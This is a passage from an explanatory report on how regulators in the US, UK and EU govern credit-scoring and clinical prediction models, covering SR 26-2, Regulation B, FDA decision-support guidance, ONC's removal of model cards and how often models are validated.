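SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences" from decisions based on incorrect or misused models. SR 26-2 refers instead to adverse *financial* consequences. If a bank with the earlier lender's profits and losses refuses 1,000 applicants because its model estimates their default risk at 12% when it is really 8%, the bank gives up only 20,000 in profit, but 920 people who would have repaid don't get a loan.

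The guidance is also unlikely to reveal this error. It suggests portfolio size as one measure of a model's importance, and neither the portfolio nor outcomes analysis includes refused applicants.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a US lender that refuses someone credit to send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The lender must give the main specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them, and it can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the applicant can also get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it.

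A notice is useful when the record is wrong, because an applicant who reads "recent missed payments" and has never missed one knows what to challenge. But a notice can be accurate even when the forecast is badly calibrated. In the example above, the bank could truthfully cite short credit histories and high card balances, and none of the 1,000 applicants could tell that their forecasts were 4 percentage points too high.

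It is also harder to give reasons for a flexible model's forecasts, because its inputs act in combination. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose forecast risk of default is above 10%, and an applicant with a short credit history and high card balances gets a forecast of 14%. Either a longer history or lower balances alone would reduce the forecast to 11%, while both together would reduce it to 7%. The notice can correctly list both reasons, but the lender doesn't have to explain how much would need to change. An applicant who only pays down the cards and applies again will still be refused.

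Regulation B requires lenders to test a scoring system only if it uses age as a predictive input, so it doesn't create a general duty to test default models. A lender that uses age must build the system on data from real applicants, validate it by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. The system also can't count old age against an applicant.

### Fair-lending law in 2026

US regulators enforce a ban on using race or sex to set loan terms. For decades they also applied a disparate-impact test, under which a neutral policy could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. A lender could defend such a policy by showing a business need, unless a less discriminatory alternative would have met that need.

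Federal agencies have been abandoning the disparate-impact test. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told its examiners in July 2025 to stop looking for disparate impact, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed amending Regulation B to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact.

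Courts decide what the act means, so a regulation alone doesn't settle the question. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under a separate law, the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. States can also bring their own cases. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, including an allegation that its underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

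A lender whose model produces unequal approval rates faces less risk from federal examiners in 2026 than before. It still needs to test the model on each group, to answer legal claims from states and private parties and to find out whether the forecasts are wrong for some customers.

### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. Like the US agencies, the authority expects banks to keep a list of their models and test the most important ones hardest. But SS1/23 has a separate principle for independent validation, and its description of model risk includes breaches of the law and damage to reputation as well as financial loss.

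Other rules protect British applicants. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination, which is broadly similar to disparate impact, and the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. A bank that knew its model overstated the risk for a group of applicants would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

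The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Lawmakers postponed the duties for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Before anyone uses a system, its provider will then have to test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The provider will also have to develop and test it on relevant and sufficiently representative data, state its accuracy in the instructions, and design it so that people can oversee it. Lenders that use the system will have to assess its effect on applicants' fundamental rights.

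| | Legal force | Harm it addresses | Testing before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | Guidance, with no criticism for non-compliance | Financial consequences | "Generally" |
| UK, SS1/23 | Supervisory expectations | Financial loss, legal breaches, damage to reputation | Expected, with independent validation |
| EU AI Act | Law, from December 2027 | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Required, against thresholds set in advance |

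Setting thresholds in advance prevents developers from deciding that results are good enough after seeing them. However, the act doesn't specify an acceptable AUC or calibration error for a default model, so a careless provider could choose much looser thresholds than a cautious one. Providers of credit-scoring systems also check their own compliance, without an outside body. The main pressure to choose sensible thresholds is the risk of a fine, which for a large company can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

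Most of these duties don't apply to models already in use before the deadline unless their design changes significantly. This could give a lender a reason to keep an old model longer than it should. Applicants get some rights before the AI Act's duties apply, under a separate directive on consumer credit that EU countries had to apply from November 20, 2026. Under that directive, someone whose credit assessment involves automated processing can ask for an explanation and for a person to review the decision.

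### Which health forecasts count as medical devices

US hospitals face no equivalent of SR 26-2. The strictest federal requirements apply to software that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device, and many forecasts fall outside that category. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the law. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

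1. It doesn't analyze a medical image or a signal, such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information about a patient, or other medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

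The model that forecast death from patients' electrocardiograms would fail the first criterion. A forecast shown directly to patients would fail the third. The Zurich forecasts of missed MRI appointments would not count as a device in the US because the law separately excludes software for administrative tasks such as scheduling.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that produced a risk score or probability did not qualify for the exemption from device requirements. The agency removed that language in January 2026, according to McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) gives the example of software that estimates a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event from test results, lifestyle and demographic information. The FDA intends to use enforcement discretion for such products, meaning it won't enforce device requirements even if the software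 counts as a device.

This leniency depends partly on the inputs. McDermott notes that software that uses data without established relevance to its recommendation won't qualify. A score based on blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking should qualify, but a model that uses how often nurses write notes might not, even if it forecasts better. Developers may therefore find it hardest to avoid regulation when their model relies on a newly discovered pattern.

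Urgency is another reason for the FDA to regulate a forecast. If a nurse has ten minutes to respond to an alert, they have little chance to examine the reasoning behind it. The FDA used to treat software for time-critical decisions as failing the third criterion and now considers the issue mainly under the fourth. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the overall approach has not changed, and the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions are time-critical. Responding to a warning that a patient may deteriorate within 24 hours probably is, while responding to a ten-year forecast of heart disease is not. It is less clear how the FDA would treat a forecast, made on the day of discharge, that a patient will return within a month.

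The National Law Review found that the FDA's new guidance still says in at least one place, perhaps by oversight, that time-critical software fails the third criterion. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider it unusual that the FDA made such large changes without asking for public comment, which might have caught the inconsistency.

### What a device developer has to show

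If a forecast counts as a medical device, the evidence its developer needs depends on the forecast's risk and on whether a similar product is already for sale. Most moderate-risk software goes through 510(k) clearance. The developer has to show that the new product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, meaning that it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. For a forecast, the evidence is usually a test of its accuracy on patients who were not in the development data.

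A developer with no similar product to compare theirs with can apply through the De Novo process. The FDA then decides whether general rules and specific controls, such as performance tests, are enough to make the new type of device reasonably safe and effective. Prenosis took this route for its sepsis software, Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the FDA authorized in 2024. Developers of later sepsis products can use it as their comparison. Devices with the highest risk need premarket approval, which generally requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

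For most forecasts, the FDA asks whether the model is accurate enough for its stated use. It usually doesn't require a randomized trial showing that fewer patients die, and it didn't for eCARTv5. Requiring trials would delay useful products and might keep small developers out of the market, but it could also stop products that, like the kidney alerts, don't help patients.

A developer that plans frequent updates can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA. The plan describes the changes the developer expects to make, how it will test each one and what result the updated model must achieve. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. Suppose the plan allows annual refitting if the AUC stays above 0.80 and the ratio of observed to expected outcomes stays between 0.9 and 1.1. The developer could not release a refitted model with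 an AUC of 0.84 and a ratio of 1.25 under the plan, because the ratio is too high.

### The end of the federal "model card"

Until late 2026, another federal requirement gave hospitals information about forecasts that the FDA did not regulate. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies hospitals' patient-record software. From January 2025, certified software that supplied a predictive tool had to show users 31 facts about it, known as source attributes or a model card. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) lists the tool's intended use, target patients, known risks, development data and external validation among them. Developers also had to identify and reduce the tool's risks and keep the model card and their risk management up to date.

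The requirement made developers disclose information but set no minimum accuracy. If nobody had externally validated a model, the developer could mark that information as unavailable. A hospital that read the card would at least have known to run its own test.

ONC abolished both the model card and the risk-management requirement in its HTI-5 rule, published on October 28, 2026. The change is due to take effect on December 28. ONC's stated aim in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) is to reduce the burden on software developers and encourage innovation. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the rule removes 14 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revises seven. The criterion on predictive tools is one of the seven. Pennic (2026) adds in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*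 that certification audits will no longer check whether developers monitor their models for declining performance.

When ONC proposed the change in December 2025, it said it had "no publicly available evidence" that model cards had improved patient care, for instance by leading hospitals to remove poor algorithms or test them on local data (Healthcare Dive, 2025). Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that ONC added in the final rule that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal nondiscrimination rules.

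The lack of evidence is a weak argument, because the requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC made the proposal, and a hospital that rejected a tool after reading its card would have had little reason to publish that. The argument about clinicians is stronger. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), from an investor newsletter, compares the requirement to paying engineers to build a screen that nobody read.

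But a large majority of public commenters opposed removing the card, and some pointed out that clinicians were never its main readers. Nonalgorithmic describes the main readers as the hospital staff who buy software, oversee it and investigate safety problems. For example, a buyer who knew that Epic had used billing codes to define sepsis could have questioned the first model's published results before switching the model on. ONC could have dropped the screen for clinicians and kept the same facts in a document for buyers.

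Hospitals can still ask for the information in their contracts, but small ones may not get it. HHS, the department that includes ONC, accepted a similar argument elsewhere in HTI-5 when it kept 13 privacy and security criteria that it had planned to remove, after most commenters objected. Gayed reports that small and rural providers were the most worried because they had the least power to negotiate for those features. They will have the same disadvantage when they ask a large supplier for its validation results, and they also have the fewest patients on whom to test the model themselves.

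Federal rules also require hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The model card had been a standard way to find out which of these inputs a tool used. Hospitals keep these duties under HTI-5, even though it removes the supplier's duty to provide the information.

The savings are hard to weigh against these losses because HHS's estimate covers the whole rule and doesn't show what the model cards cost. HHS estimates the savings at $108.1 million a year, or about $1.55 billion in today's value if they continue forever and are discounted at 7% a year. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of record software, welcomed several of the changes. Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that hospitals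 and others had told HHS earlier in the year that they wanted more help evaluating AI tools.

### Reporting standards

Medical researchers have developed checklists that make it easier to judge a model from its published tests. Gary Collins and others published TRIPOD+AI in 2024 for studies that develop a prediction model or test its performance. Its 27 items cover what authors should report, including where the data came from, how they defined the outcome, chose the sample size and handled missing values, and how well the model performed. For later stages of testing, DECIDE-AI covers small studies of a system in live use, and CONSORT-AI covers randomized trials.

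A paper can satisfy every item on the TRIPOD+AI checklist and still describe a useless model. For example, it might report that a model tested on 60 patients, nine of whom died, had an AUC of 0.55 with a wide confidence interval. The checklist is still useful, because a hospital can see from the reported results that it should not use the model.

PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers judge how far to trust a study of a prediction model and whether its results apply to the patients of interest. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they tested it, grouped under participants and data, predictors, outcome and analysis. Readers should rate a study as having a high risk of bias if, for example, one of the model's inputs revealed the outcome.

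The risk-of-bias rating applies to the study, but buyers can easily misread it as a rating of the model. A large, careful external validation could have a low risk of bias and find an AUC of 0.63, which would be trustworthy evidence that the model ranks patients poorly. A study with a high risk of bias may involve a good model that nobody has tested properly. Both checklists also depend on what researchers publish, so they are of little help with a commercial model whose developer has published nothing.

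### How often anyone tests

Most published clinical models are not tested again. A cohort study that followed such models over time estimated that, within ten years, 16% would be externally validated and 1% would have an impact assessment, which examines how using a model affects decisions or patients.

These figures don't show how many untested models hospitals use. Researchers publish many models that nobody intends to use, and validating all of them would waste effort. Hospitals also test models without publishing the results. But a doctor who finds a promising model in a journal will probably find no independent evidence about it.

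Surveys of hospitals give a better picture of models in use. Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 65% of 2,425 US hospitals surveyed for 2023 used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals that built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger health system were more likely to test locally. ONC's figures for 2024 were higher, with 82% of hospitals using predictive AI evaluating it for accuracy and 74% for bias.

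Part of the apparent rise may come from differences in how the two analyses counted evaluations. Neither analysis shows how good the tests were. A hospital could truthfully report that it had evaluated accuracy whether it compared a sepsis model's alerts with 15 cases or ran a silent trial on 20,000 patients. It is more worrying that the hospitals with the least money were the least likely to test. They will also find it hardest to replace the information on the model card.

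Buyers of AI can find problems by keeping records, as Medicare did in its WISeR pilot, which uses AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic describes records of the pilot that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six AI suppliers over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers approved more than half of the rest, raising the total to 84%.

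Unlike the reversal rate in the nH Predict lawsuit, these figures cover all the requests. They still aren't an error rate, because the AI may have passed doubtful cases to a person as intended, and the records don't show whether the reviewers were right. But denying every request the AI did not approve would have more than doubled refusals, from 16 to 38 in every 100.

Banks reveal less, because they usually keep validation reports confidential. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of 118 British financial firms already used AI. Only 34% said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they partially did, often because another company had developed it. A bank that partially understands a model it bought can still compare the model's forecasts with its own borrowers' repayments, but it will find it much harder to judge whether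 the model is likely to keep working when those borrowers change.
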